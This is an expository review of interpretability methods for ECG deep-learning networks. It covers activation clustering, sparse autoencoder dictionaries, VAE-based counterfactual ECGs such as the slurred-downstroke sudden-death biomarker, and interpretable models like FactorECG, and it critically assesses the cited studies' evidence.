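In *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) grouped moments of the ECG by the combined output of many units instead of examining single units. They used the architecture of the Brazilian network, which has five convolutional blocks. Each block produces a list of numbers for every short stretch of the ECG. They joined the lists from the last three blocks into one long list for each moment of the recording, then sorted the moments into 20 clusters with k-means, without using diagnostic labels. K-means assigns each item to the nearest of 20 centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats.

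In a network trained on PTB-XL to recognise five broad diagnostic classes, the clusters corresponded to parts of the heartbeat. Three of them covered the start, peak and end of the T wave, mostly in normal ECGs. Other clusters were more common in particular diseases. The clusters could also identify brief events. The network classified one ECG labelled as a conduction disorder as normal, but a cluster associated with conduction disorders marked the three abnormal beats.

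Boubekki and colleagues tested how much of the network's output the clusters capture by calculating the share of each ECG that fell into each cluster and training a random forest on these 20 numbers. The forest matched 93% of the network's predictions and reached an AUROC of 0.77 for the true labels, close to the network's 0.79. A forest trained on the raw voltages reached only 0.56. However, the network was weak for this dataset. The two networks of Wagner and colleagues averaged 0.92 and 0.93 on 23 finer diagnoses. It is unclear whether 20 clusters would capture as much of a stronger network's output.

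They also applied clustering to the age network of Lima and colleagues. Two clusters made up most of the ECGs of people predicted to be very young, but almost disappeared above a predicted age of 40. In a 35-year-old whose predicted age was 57, the end of the QRS complex fell into a cluster associated with older people. This shows which part of the ECG to examine, but not whether the network used a notch, a slow downslope or something else. Two other clusters contained only the zeros added at the ends of the recording.

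K-means also assigns each moment of an ECG to exactly one cluster, although a moment can have several properties at once. For example, it might fall within a wide QRS complex, belong to a paced beat, and come from a noisy lead.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder allows such combinations. It rewrites an embedding x as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in two steps:

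z = TopK(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix E and the constants b and c produce one number for each dictionary feature. TopK keeps the largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero, so z is a long list of mostly zeros. Each column of D is the direction of one dictionary feature in the embedding space. Multiplying each direction by its value in z and adding the results gives x̂, a reconstruction of the original embedding.

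To see how this can undo superposition, suppose a network stores three rare findings in two units, using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An ECG has only the second finding, at strength 2, so its embedding is (−1, 1.73). Multiplying the matching coordinates of the embedding and each direction, then adding the products, gives −1, 2 and −1. TopK keeps the 2, and the decoder reconstructs (−1, 1.73) exactly. If the first two findings were both present at strength 1, the same calculation would give 0.5 for each instead of 1. The method therefore works best when few features are active at once.

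Nobody supplies the directions in advance. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise a loss, which in *CADENCE* is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖(x − x̂) − r̂‖²

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second deals with dead features, which are never active and so would otherwise never receive a correction. The program uses some of the features that have been inactive for a long time to compute r̂, an estimate of the error left by the active features. This allows the inactive features to become active again. The weight α is small, 0.03 here.

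Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term in the training loss involves cardiology. Researchers hope that a few active features can reconstruct an embedding well only if they correspond to real properties of the ECG, but training does not guarantee this.

### A dictionary for one foundation model

*CADENCE* applied this method to CSFM, a six-layer transformer that represents each 100 ms patch of each lead with 768 numbers. The researchers trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on about nine million patches from 150,000 American hospital ECGs, with an average of 128 features active per patch. The reconstructions captured 96.8% of the variance, and 21% of the features were dead. Training on ten times as much data hardly improved the reconstruction.

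To compare features with diagnoses, the researchers took each feature's highest activation in the recording. The diagnoses came from keywords in the ECG machine's reports, so software assigned the labels, not a cardiologist. Some of the best single features in the last layer tracked these labels closely.

| Diagnosis | Best of 8,192 dictionary features (AUROC) | Best of 768 raw units (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
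| Slow sinus rhythm | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Old infarction, front of the heart | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Low QRS voltage | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Enlarged left ventricle | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Average of all 16 diagnoses | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The two weakest results in the table are for conditions that cardiologists recognise largely by voltage. CSFM rescales every lead to the same spread before analysing it, which removes absolute voltages, so this information may never have reached the embedding.

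Linear probes on all the dictionary features did slightly better than probes on the raw embedding, with an average AUROC of 0.95 versus 0.93. Part of this gain may come from pooling rather than the dictionary, because the dictionary probes used each feature's highest value in the recording, while the raw probes used an average over all patches. Averaging dilutes brief events such as premature beats, for which the gain was fairly large (0.946 versus 0.915). The gain was almost zero for atrial fibrillation.

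The probes make some predictions easier to inspect. For right bundle branch block, the features with the largest weights were active at the end of the QRS complex in leads V1 and V2, where cardiologists look for a second R wave.

### Removing a feature from the embedding

The researchers also tested whether removing a dictionary feature changes a prediction. They trained linear predictors to estimate left bundle branch block, a wide QRS complex, age and death within a year from the last layer's embedding. For each target, they found the feature that contributed most to the predictor's output. They then reduced this feature to zero in 80 ECGs with confident positive predictions, reconstructed the embedding and ran the predictor again.

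The predicted log-odds fell by 0.62 for left bundle branch block, 0.40 for a wide QRS complex, 0.36 for age and 0.27 for death. A fall of 0.62 multiplies the odds by about 0.54, so a probability of 95% would drop to about 91%. Two control features, a random one of similar frequency and strength and one for atrial fibrillation, left the predictions unchanged.

Much of this result follows from the design, so it is weaker evidence that the features matter than it appears. The decoder and the predictor are both linear, so removing a feature must lower the output by exactly what the feature contributed. The researchers had chosen the feature with the largest contribution. They had also chosen an atrial fibrillation feature at right angles to the predictor, so removing it could hardly have had an effect.

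The test also shows nothing about how CSFM itself processes the features, because it used the last layer. Removing a feature from an earlier layer and running the remaining layers would be more informative.

### Descriptions written by a language model

A dictionary of thousands of features is too large for cardiologists to name by hand, so *CADENCE* used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini. For each feature, the model wrote a short description based on pictures of the ECG segments that activated it most and a summary of the leads and parts of the beat involved. *CADENCE* tested each description by having the model predict, from the description alone, how active the feature would be in new segments. The median rank correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.65 across 1,000 features, and the correlation exceeded 0.3 for 92% of them.

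These 1,000 features were a random sample from only the 2,991 that passed a filter. The filter removed features that were dead, rare, weak, nearly always active or spread over many leads. The researchers excluded the last group because almost all the features whose descriptions failed in a pilot were spread over many leads. If the sample is representative, about 2,750 features, roughly a third of the dictionary, have descriptions that pass the 0.3 mark.

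The paper is inconsistent about whether the model saw any diagnostic text. According to one passage, it saw none, but the printed prompt includes common phrases from the machine reports as extra context. The phrases probably had little effect, because adding the full reports raised the median correlation only from 0.665 to 0.670.

The precision of the names is a bigger concern. Two of the paper's three example features received the same name, "aVR pre-QRS notch", although they are separate entries in the dictionary. The researchers checked that a description does not predict the activity of a dissimilar feature, but a harder test would use a feature active in the same lead and part of the beat. All three examples also refer to aVR, a lead that can be calculated from leads I and II, so the lead in the name is partly a matter of convention.

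### Six models and 450 dictionaries

Duan used the same type of autoencoder to compare CSFM with five other foundation models. The study produced 450 dictionaries by covering five depths in each model, five dictionary sizes from 768 to 24,576 features, and three random starting points. For each of 49 measurements in PTB-XL, Duan picked the dictionary feature with the highest correlation on training ECGs and then measured its correlation on ECGs from other patients.

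Averaged over the measurements, depths and dictionary sizes, the correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.35 depending on the model. A feature with a correlation of 0.35 explains only 12% of a measurement's variance. But in the best model, ECG-JEPA, 8 of the 49 measurements had an average correlation of at least 0.5, and 4 reached 0.6. Heart rate and QRS duration were among the easiest measurements to find.

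The table gives the results for dictionaries of 6,144 features. The random dictionaries contain directions that Duan drew by chance instead of training them.

| Model | Best raw unit | Best dictionary feature | Best random feature | Best 16 dictionary features together | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| CSFM | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
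| ECG-FM | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| ST-MEM | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The trained dictionary's best feature beat the best random one by 0.03 to 0.09. But the best raw unit beat both in all six models, even though the dictionary had eight times as many candidates. The whole dictionary retained only 80 to 87% of the correlation that a probe on the raw embedding achieved. Even 16 features together fell well short of that, so the information about a typical measurement was still spread over many features.

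Larger dictionaries brought little benefit, and the share of dead features rose from 2% in the smallest to 60% in the largest. When Duan repeated the study on 100,000 American ECGs with seven measurements, the smallest dictionaries matched the measurements best. This suggests that superposition is not the main obstacle for these measurements, since a larger dictionary should otherwise have separated them better.

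### A different dictionary from every training run

Duan also checked whether training a dictionary again gives the same features. For each pair of training runs, Duan matched up to 256 of the most active features from each so that their directions were as similar as possible. In the American data, the matched features were more similar than random pairs by only 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the model. For identical dictionaries, this difference would be close to 1.

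The 256 directions were more consistent as a set, spanning spaces that overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78 between runs, where 1 means the same space. So two runs can divide much the same information in different ways. On the usual measure, two random sets of 256 directions in 768 dimensions would overlap by about 0.33. The real baseline is probably higher, because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and any dictionary that reconstructs them well must cover the main ones.

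The same instability occurs in language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared in runs with different starting points. Autoencoders that use TopK were less stable than an older type that penalises total activity. *CADENCE* and Duan both use a version of TopK, so switching to the older type might make their features somewhat more stable.

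Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while individual unstable features had little effect. In artificial data, the method could find the right space but not the individual features within it. Researchers who want to name an ECG model's features could therefore train several dictionaries and keep only the features that recur.

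Other common quality checks are also weak evidence that a dictionary has found real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real networks, autoencoders with partly random features scored almost as well as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and worked about equally well for editing the network's behaviour. The high explained variance and readable descriptions in *CADENCE* therefore don't establish that its features are the ones CSFM uses.

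### Why do the two ECG studies disagree?

*CADENCE* found that dictionary features outperformed raw units, and Duan found the reverse, even for the same foundation model. The two papers come from one group at Rice University and share a first author, so a difference in skill or software probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

*CADENCE* chose the best feature for each diagnosis on the same test ECGs that it used to report the AUROC, which inflates the result. However, chance can explain only a small part of the result. Even for the rarest diagnosis, a lowered ST segment, which had about 200 cases among roughly 15,000 test ECGs, the best of 8,192 independent features would reach an AUROC of only about 0.58 if none carried any information about the diagnosis. The best of 768 would reach about 0.57.

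The dictionary also has more than ten times as many candidates, but the paper's figures suggest that this advantage is limited. In the first layer, where the dictionary had the same advantage in numbers, its best features averaged 0.73 over the 16 diagnoses, compared with 0.74 for the best raw units. Allowing raw units from any of the six layers gives 4,608 candidates and raises their average from 0.78 to 0.82, which is still below the 0.88 for the last layer's dictionary.

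The studies also compared features with different kinds of clinical information. Most of the diagnoses in *CADENCE* are absent from most recordings, which suits features that are usually zero, whereas Duan's measurements mostly have a value in every ECG. With 96 of 6,144 features active at a time, the average feature is active in 1.6% of cases. If a feature simply switched on for the 1.6% of patients with the fastest heart rates, and heart rates followed a bell curve, its correlation with heart rate would be 0.32. The low correlations are therefore partly due to how rarely each feature is active. There must be another reason too, because the average feature in the smallest dictionaries is active in 12.5% of cases, which would allow a correlation of 0.62, yet the observed correlations were hardly higher there.

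Another difference is that *CADENCE* split each recording into 1,200 patches, while Duan appears to have used one embedding for the whole ECG. A feature for a premature beat is easier to isolate in the patch where the beat occurs. Yet *CADENCE* reports that its dictionary outperformed the raw units on 49 measurements in PTB-XL, the setting in which Duan found the opposite. Running both procedures on the same embeddings, with features chosen on training ECGs, would show which difference matters.

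The evidence for giving features clinical names is strongest for distinct, familiar findings. Some single features in *CADENCE* identify atrial fibrillation and the bundle branch blocks more accurately than selection effects can explain, and the dictionary still outperformed the raw units on broad diagnostic classes in PTB-XL, where cardiologists supplied the labels. For ordinary measurements, the dictionaries are no better than the raw units as a source of names. Any name applies only to a feature in one dictionary until researchers find the same feature in others.

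Duan did find that, with equal numbers of candidates, editing dictionary features changed unrelated measurements less than editing raw units did. The test edited five features or five raw units to shift the predicted value of one measurement by a set amount. The changes in unrelated measurements were typically 0.7 to 1.1 times as large as the intended change with dictionary features, and 1.3 to 2.1 times as large with raw units. The comparison was possible in only five of the six models, and for only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements in each.

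## Can the pattern a network has found be drawn as an ECG?

Duan shifted predicted measurements by editing an embedding, but an embedding is a list of numbers that nobody can read as a heartbeat. A generative model can turn such a list back into a trace. Researchers use these models to make counterfactual ECGs, synthetic traces that differ from a real one just enough to change a network's prediction. A cardiologist can compare the two traces, describe the difference in shape, and look for it in other patients. In 2026, a team led by Ziad Obermeyer at the University of California, Berkeley, used this method to find what appears to be a new sign of sudden cardiac death risk.

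### Compressing an ECG to a few numbers

A common generator for this purpose is the variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an ECG to a short list of latent numbers, and the decoder draws an ECG from such a list. The encoder doesn't give each latent number an exact value. It gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program draws the value at random from that bell curve:

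z = μ + σε

Here ε is a random number drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In *CARE-ECG* (2026), for example, the encoder summarises a ten-second, 12-lead recording as a fixed-length list, then calculates the means and variances from that list.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the original ECG x and the decoder's drawing x̂. The second part, summed over the latent numbers, measures how far each bell curve is from the standard one. A latent number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every ECG adds nothing to the second part, but it carries no information. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds ½(4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61) ≈ 3.8. If β is 1, this precision lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 3.8.

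Without the second part, the encoder could place the training ECGs at isolated points, and the decoder would not learn to produce realistic traces between them. Random sampling and the penalty for departing from a common bell curve make the regions for neighbouring ECGs overlap. A small change in the latent numbers then usually produces a small change in the trace, which still looks like an ECG.

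Both parts follow from the aim of making real ECGs probable under the model. The exact probability of an ECG is an average over every possible list of latent numbers, which is too much to calculate. *AVCG* (2026) sets out the standard solution, for a variant with an added condition, which is to maximise a lower bound instead:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

In this formula, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for one ECG, p(z) is the standard bell curve, and E is an average over values drawn from q. If the decoder's errors follow a bell curve, the first term is the negative squared error, apart from constants. KL measures the difference between two distributions and equals the second part of the loss.

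A larger β pushes the model towards using fewer latent numbers, ideally one for each separate property of the ECG. In *A Novel Variational Autoencoder Framework for Explainable AI‐ECG*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues trained such a model on more than three million ECGs to find continuous axes that clinicians can interpret. FactorECG makes its predictions directly from latent numbers of this kind.

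### Moving the numbers until the prediction changes

The decoder can draw ECGs but has no information about which ones are dangerous. That comes from a separate predictor, the network that researchers want to explain. The program encodes a real ECG, draws it with the decoder and passes the drawing to the predictor. It then calculates how the predictor's score would change with each latent number, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the score:

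z ← z + η ∇r(D(z))

D is the decoder, r is the predictor's score and η sets the step size. Suppose there are only two latent numbers, and the score rises by 0.3 per unit of the first and falls by 0.1 per unit of the second. With η = 0.1, the first number goes up by 0.03, the second goes down by 0.01, and the score rises by about 0.01. The program repeats this until the prediction has changed enough. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

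Many versions also penalise distance from the original. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) searches in the opposite direction, from disease to health, for latent numbers that produce a drawing the classifier classifies as normal but that stays close to the patient's own data. It then uses this healthy version, instead of a flat line for example, as the baseline for attribution methods such as integrated gradients.

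Changing the voltages directly would be simpler, but tiny changes spread over thousands of them can often change a network's prediction while looking like noise to a person. The decoder prevents most such changes because it has learned to draw only ECG-like traces.

A counterfactual ECG can show whether the T wave's timing, height or shape changes, while a heat map can only mark the wave. Counterfactual ECGs can also show waves disappearing and relations between distant points, which are hard to show on a heat map. Jang and Jo used StyleGAN, a generator trained to produce traces that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, to alter one ECG until their detector's probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The P waves shrank and the intervals between beats became irregular, as they do in the disease.

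The wave shapes also became irregular, so the peaks varied more from beat to beat. Jang and Jo do not consider this change directly attributable to atrial fibrillation. A reader who didn't already know the signs of the disease could not have told which changes to take seriously.

### Swapping in pieces of real ECGs

In *UniCoMTE*, Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025) use real ECGs instead of a generator. Their program takes an ECG that the classifier assigns to another diagnosis and copies segments of it into the patient's ECG until the prediction changes. They applied it to a network that recognises six abnormalities of rhythm and conduction. Changing an abnormal prediction took an average of 2.93 segments, each from one lead. Swaps that corrected one false alarm also corrected 43 to 58% of the other false alarms for the same diagnosis, so they seem to reflect errors that the network makes repeatedly.

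Medical experts gave the explanations an average rating of 3.69 out of 5 for how much they clarified the diagnostic criteria. But a counterfactual built from pieces of real ECGs can still be misleading. One that was meant to remove a left bundle branch block disturbed the PR intervals and introduced an atrioventricular block. Another contained flat stretches from a poor recording. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) also builds counterfactuals from real recordings, but first aligns them at the R peaks, which should prevent some timing mismatches.

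Two more failures concerned a slow heart rate. The experts objected that the rate was about 50 beats a minute both before and after the swap. The explanations may still have been faithful to the network, because a counterfactual ECG shows what would change the network's prediction, which can differ from what would cure the patient. The Brazilian network of Ribeiro and colleagues, trained on the same six abnormalities, made many of its errors close to its limit of 50 beats a minute, so a tiny change there could plausibly reverse a prediction.

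In these examples, the experts knew what the disease looks like on an ECG. Obermeyer's team applied the method to a prediction for which nobody had a complete set of signs.

### A network trained on death certificates

Sudden cardiac death usually occurs when a chaotic rhythm stops the heart from pumping. An implanted defibrillator can end such a rhythm with a shock, but doctors struggle to identify who needs one. Their main criterion is a low LVEF, which misses many people who later die suddenly.

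Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, collected 441,614 ECGs from 187,677 patients in the Swedish region of Halland. They linked the ECGs to death certificates and trained a 64-layer convolutional network. Code & Cure's *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, a podcast by a physician and an AI researcher, explains that the team trained the network on several related tasks at once because sudden death is rare. One task was to predict sudden death among all patients. Another used only patients who died within a year, so recognising general illness would not have been enough to do well. A third was to detect a reduced LVEF in patients with an ultrasound scan.

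The team held out 40% of the data during development. According to the *Peer Review File*, they planned to retrain the network on the other 60%, freeze it and only then use the held-out data. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the published results for 119,541 held-out ECGs from 35,885 patients under 80. The AUROC for sudden death within a year was 0.872, compared with 0.837 on different patients in the draft that the referees saw. The improvement may come from the larger training set, and it suggests that the team had not tuned the network to the data they had already seen.

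| Group in the Swedish test data | Share of the sample | Sudden cardiac deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| High risk according to the network | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| Reduced LVEF | 1.9% | 4.6% |

The LVEF criterion missed 86.1% of the high-risk group. Many of these patients had probably never had a scan, as the subgroup figures for the earlier draft suggest that about half of the flagged ECGs came from patients with no recorded LVEF. The network also flagged patients whose LVEF was known to be normal, and they died suddenly at a rate of 6.4% a year, higher than the rate for patients with a reduced LVEF.

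The tests outside Sweden used other outcomes. In 251,858 ECGs from a health system in San Diego, the network predicted ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia, two rhythms that can cause sudden death, with an AUROC of 0.822. The 2.2% of ECGs with the highest predicted risk had an annual rate of these rhythms of 29.1%, compared with 3.8% overall. In Taiwan, the network distinguished 96 ECGs recorded before a cardiac arrest from 4,011 controls with an AUROC of 0.767.

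One referee called these comparisons "forced" and suggested moving some of them to the supplement or dropping them. Obermeyer and colleagues replied that every definition of sudden cardiac death has weaknesses, so success with several of them is informative. That success does make it less likely that the network had merely learned how Swedish doctors fill in death certificates. But neither test measured sudden death in a general population, so the 7% figure applies only to Sweden.

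High-risk patients who already had a defibrillator were 54.4% less likely to die suddenly than expected. Doctors had chosen who received the devices, so other differences between the patients could partly explain this. The researchers call for randomised trials, according to Patient Care Online.

### The slurred downstroke

To find out what the network had detected, Obermeyer and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder to draw heartbeats. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* describes how they gradually changed a real low-risk patient's ECG into a high-risk version, a process they call morphing. According to Code & Cure, this took several thousand small steps, which together form a kind of film of a heartbeat becoming more dangerous.

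Some of the changes were familiar to cardiologists. The electrical axis, the average direction in which the impulse travels through the ventricles, shifted to the left. The R wave, which normally grows taller from one chest lead to the next, grew less than usual. Cardiologists associate this poor R-wave progression with damage from a reduced blood supply. These results are a useful check on the method, because a morph with no known sign of heart disease would have been hard to believe.

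The unfamiliar change was at the end of the QRS complex in lead aVL. In the low-risk version, the trace rises to the R peak, drops below the baseline and returns to it. In the high-risk version, it falls more slowly and does not go below the baseline. One referee described this as a missing S wave, while the researchers call it a slurred downstroke.

Researchers can turn a visible pattern into an engineered feature. The team measured slurring in real ECGs using the first and second differences of the QRS waveform. The first difference is the change in voltage from one sample to the next, and the second is the change in the first. At 500 samples a second, a 1 mV fall that lasts 20 ms drops by 0.1 mV per sample, while one that lasts 40 ms drops by 0.05 mV per sample. Slurring spreads the change in voltage over more time, so it makes the first difference smaller.

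At the time of the review, the team had not released the network's weights, citing uncertainty about European privacy law. Other researchers can still calculate the two differences in their own ECGs and test whether they predict sudden death.

### How much of the risk is in lead aVL?

One referee found it "almost startling" that a change in a single lead was so strongly linked to the network's predictions. The referee asked whether repeating the morphing gave the same result, and how well the network would do with aVL alone. The answers are in the *Peer Review File* and use the earlier draft's data, in which 0.52% of ECGs preceded a sudden death within a year.

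Obermeyer and colleagues calculated the two differences in every lead. They also trained 12 new networks, each on a single lead. The table gives some of the results. The last column is the annual rate of sudden death for the 1.8% of ECGs that each network ranked highest.

| Lead | AUROC of first difference | AUROC of second difference | AUROC of single-lead network | Sudden deaths per year in that network's top 1.8% |
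|---|---|---|---|---|
| aVL | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| III | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 2.1% |
| aVR | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 3.8% |
| V3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 4.1% |
| V5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 4.7% |
| All 12 leads | – | – | 0.84 | 6.1% |

Any single lead gives an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.82, close to the 0.84 for all 12, and aVL is one of the weaker ones. The researchers concluded that the predictive information is spread across the leads, while the change people can see is concentrated in aVL. They wrote that this challenged their earlier belief and suggested a diffuse process in the heart muscle. Some of the shared information may be less specific, such as age, which networks can estimate from an ECG and which affects the risk of sudden death.

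The changes are also concentrated in aVL partly because of how people display ECGs. aVL can be calculated from leads I and II, so any change in aVL must also be present in at least one of them, even if it is harder to see there.

The single-lead networks were worse at finding the patients at highest risk. The best single-lead rate in the table is 4.7%, for V5, compared with 6.1% for the full network. (The paper's text instead gives 4.9%, for V3.) Combining the leads therefore matters most for choosing the small group that doctors might want to treat.

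The slur accounts for only part of the prediction. The patients ranked highest by the second difference in aVL have a death rate of 1.6%, about three times the average, while those ranked highest by the full network have a rate nearly 12 times the average. The gap is clearer in lead V3, where the two differences are almost useless, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.52. The network trained on V3 alone reaches 0.82, so it must be using something else. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the two differences only roughly measure the shape in the morph, and that this shape is only part of what the network uses. They present the slur as a source of hypotheses about physiology rather than as a replacement for the network.

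### Is the slur a known sign in another form?

Another referee pointed out that a missing S wave in aVL also occurs with left axis deviation and left anterior fascicular block. If the slur only reflected these conditions, it would provide no information beyond the axis that ECG machines already report.

The team ran regressions that predicted sudden death from one of the new differences together with standard measurements, including heart rate, QRS duration, the QT interval and the axis. The annual rate of sudden death was 0.10 percentage points higher when the first difference in aVL was one standard deviation lower, and 0.08 points higher for a similar shift of the axis to the left. The slur therefore adds about as much as left axis deviation, and both effects are modest.

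The evidence for the second difference in aVL is weaker. It was associated with only 0.03 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It predicted dangerous rhythms better, at 0.12 points, but this was still less than the 0.29 for the axis. The strongest association with sudden death was again for the first difference, in V5, at 0.17 points compared with only 0.03 for the axis.

Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, reports that the slur predicts sudden death independently, which in these regressions means independently of the standard ECG measurements. The control variables listed in the review file include neither age nor sex, so some of the association could arise because slurring is more common in older patients or in men.

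Obermeyer and colleagues also considered other known signs. One is a delayed R peak, but the morph mainly changes the later part of the QRS complex, and the R peak came no later than usual in high-risk ECGs. A notched QRS complex, which can follow a heart attack, would probably increase the two differences rather than reduce them. Late potentials, which are faint signals after the QRS complex, are too small to see on a standard ECG. A wide QRS complex was not associated with the differences, and the regressions controlled for QRS duration.

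### Scarring as a possible cause

The researchers suggest that the slur appears when the impulse breaks up as it passes through scarred muscle. Such disorganised conduction could also set off a dangerous rhythm, which would explain the deaths. Lead aVL records the heart from the upper left, and Code & Cure reports that the team suspects a conduction problem in that area. A problem in one area fits poorly with their other conclusion, that the process is diffuse and detectable in most leads.

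There is some preliminary evidence for scarring. According to Scientific American, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the heart in some of the high-risk patients showed subtle, diffuse fibrosis, a form of scarring. Obermeyer cautions that no biopsies have confirmed the link. Even a firm link between fibrosis and high risk would not show that fibrosis causes the slur, because the network flags patients for many reasons. A more direct test would compare patients who have the slur with patients who have the same predicted risk but no slur, to see whether fibrosis is more common in those with the slur.

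A follow-up study may provide more evidence. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) reports that clinicians will offer flagged patients a patch that monitors the heart continuously. The patches could record dangerous rhythms but can't show scar tissue.

### What the generator may leave out or add

A morph can show only what the decoder can draw. Compressing an ECG to a few numbers loses detail, and a model trained to minimise squared error loses small, brief features first because they contribute little to the error. A notch lasting a few milliseconds might disappear even if the predictor relied on it. Obermeyer's generator also draws individual heartbeats, according to Code & Cure, so its morphs could not show a risk that depends on variation between beats.

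Researchers can estimate this loss by comparing the predictor's outputs for the real ECG and the decoder's copy of it. If the predicted risk is 5% for the real ECG but only 2% for the copy, the copy lacks something the predictor uses, and morphs made from the copy are unlikely to show what is missing.

The result can also depend on the starting ECG. Suppose that a network gives a high score if it finds either of two signs. If the starting ECG already has a hint of the first, the program will probably strengthen it, and the second may never appear. One of the referees raised this concern, and the researchers replied that several runs had consistently shown the most visible change in aVL, but they didn't say how many runs or starting ECGs they had used. Their more rigorous experiment measured the differences in all 12 leads and tested whether slurring predicts death in real patients. That is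 strong evidence that the slur is more than a quirk of one morph, but it doesn't show whether other starting ECGs would reveal other signs.

Conversely, the generator may draw changes that the predictor ignores. One latent number may control both QRS width and the direction of the T wave, because the two often change together. A morph that changes the QRS width will then also invert the T wave, even if the predictor responds only to the QRS complex. In *Explainable ECG analysis by explicit information disentanglement with VAEs*, van der Valk, Atsma and colleagues (2025) partly address this by separating the latent numbers related to the diagnosis from the rest. This can keep properties unrelated to the diagnosis fixed, but two signs of the same disease may still change together.

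A more direct method is to edit one part of a real trace by hand and see how the score changes. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes such tests, in which researchers might gradually lengthen the PR interval. To test the slur, researchers could flatten only the end of the QRS complex, adjust the other limb leads to match, and check whether the predicted risk rises.

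*Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals* (Marks, 2026) applied a similar method to networks that estimate emotions from brain recordings. With the basic method, only 24.4% of the counterfactuals for one network and 48.6% for the other still had the intended effect after the decoder turned them into signals. Keeping the latent numbers close to typical values and further refining the results raised these figures to 67.3% and 88.8%. Edits restricted to the first and last 250 ms of each six-second window were still enough to reverse all 202 of the changed predictions that Marks tested.

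## Can a model be built on features that clinicians can inspect?

Heat maps, student models, dictionaries and counterfactual ECGs are attempts to explain a network that has already been trained. The alternative is to design the model so that every prediction is computed from quantities a clinician can inspect. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this approach wherever decisions have serious consequences. In her view, explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm.

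An explanation that agreed with the network on every ECG could replace the network. Any other explanation describes the network wrongly on some ECGs, and a clinician looking at one patient usually can't tell whether that patient's ECG is one of them. The Mayo student models, which left about 30% of the networks' output unexplained, would have this problem.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also suggests that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box, and recommends aiming for an interpretable model that is just as accurate. This can be tested for ECGs, and the results depend heavily on the task.

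### FactorECG

The best-known attempt is FactorECG, which researchers at the University Medical Center Utrecht published in 2022. They trained its variational autoencoder on 1.14 million averaged beats from 251,473 patients, without diagnostic labels. The autoencoder had 32 latent variables, called factors, but only 21 carried useful information.

To show what a factor does, the program sets all the factors to zero, which produces the average ECG. It then varies one factor from −5 to 5 and draws the resulting ECGs. Raising factor 10, for example, produces an ECG with a faster heart rate.

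For 35 ordinary diagnostic statements, such as left bundle branch block, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the factors:

log-odds = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is the patient's value for one factor and each w is its weight. Low values of factor 26 are associated with left bundle branch block. If its weight for that diagnosis were −1 and a patient's value were −3, the factor would add 3 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds by about 20. A cardiologist could look up the drawing of factor 26 and judge whether that contribution makes sense.

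The researchers also predicted an LVEF below 35% and death within a year. In both cases they compared FactorECG with an ordinary deep network.

| Task | FactorECG (AUROC) | Ordinary network (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic statements (average) | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| LVEF below 35% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Death within a year | 0.76 | 0.75 |

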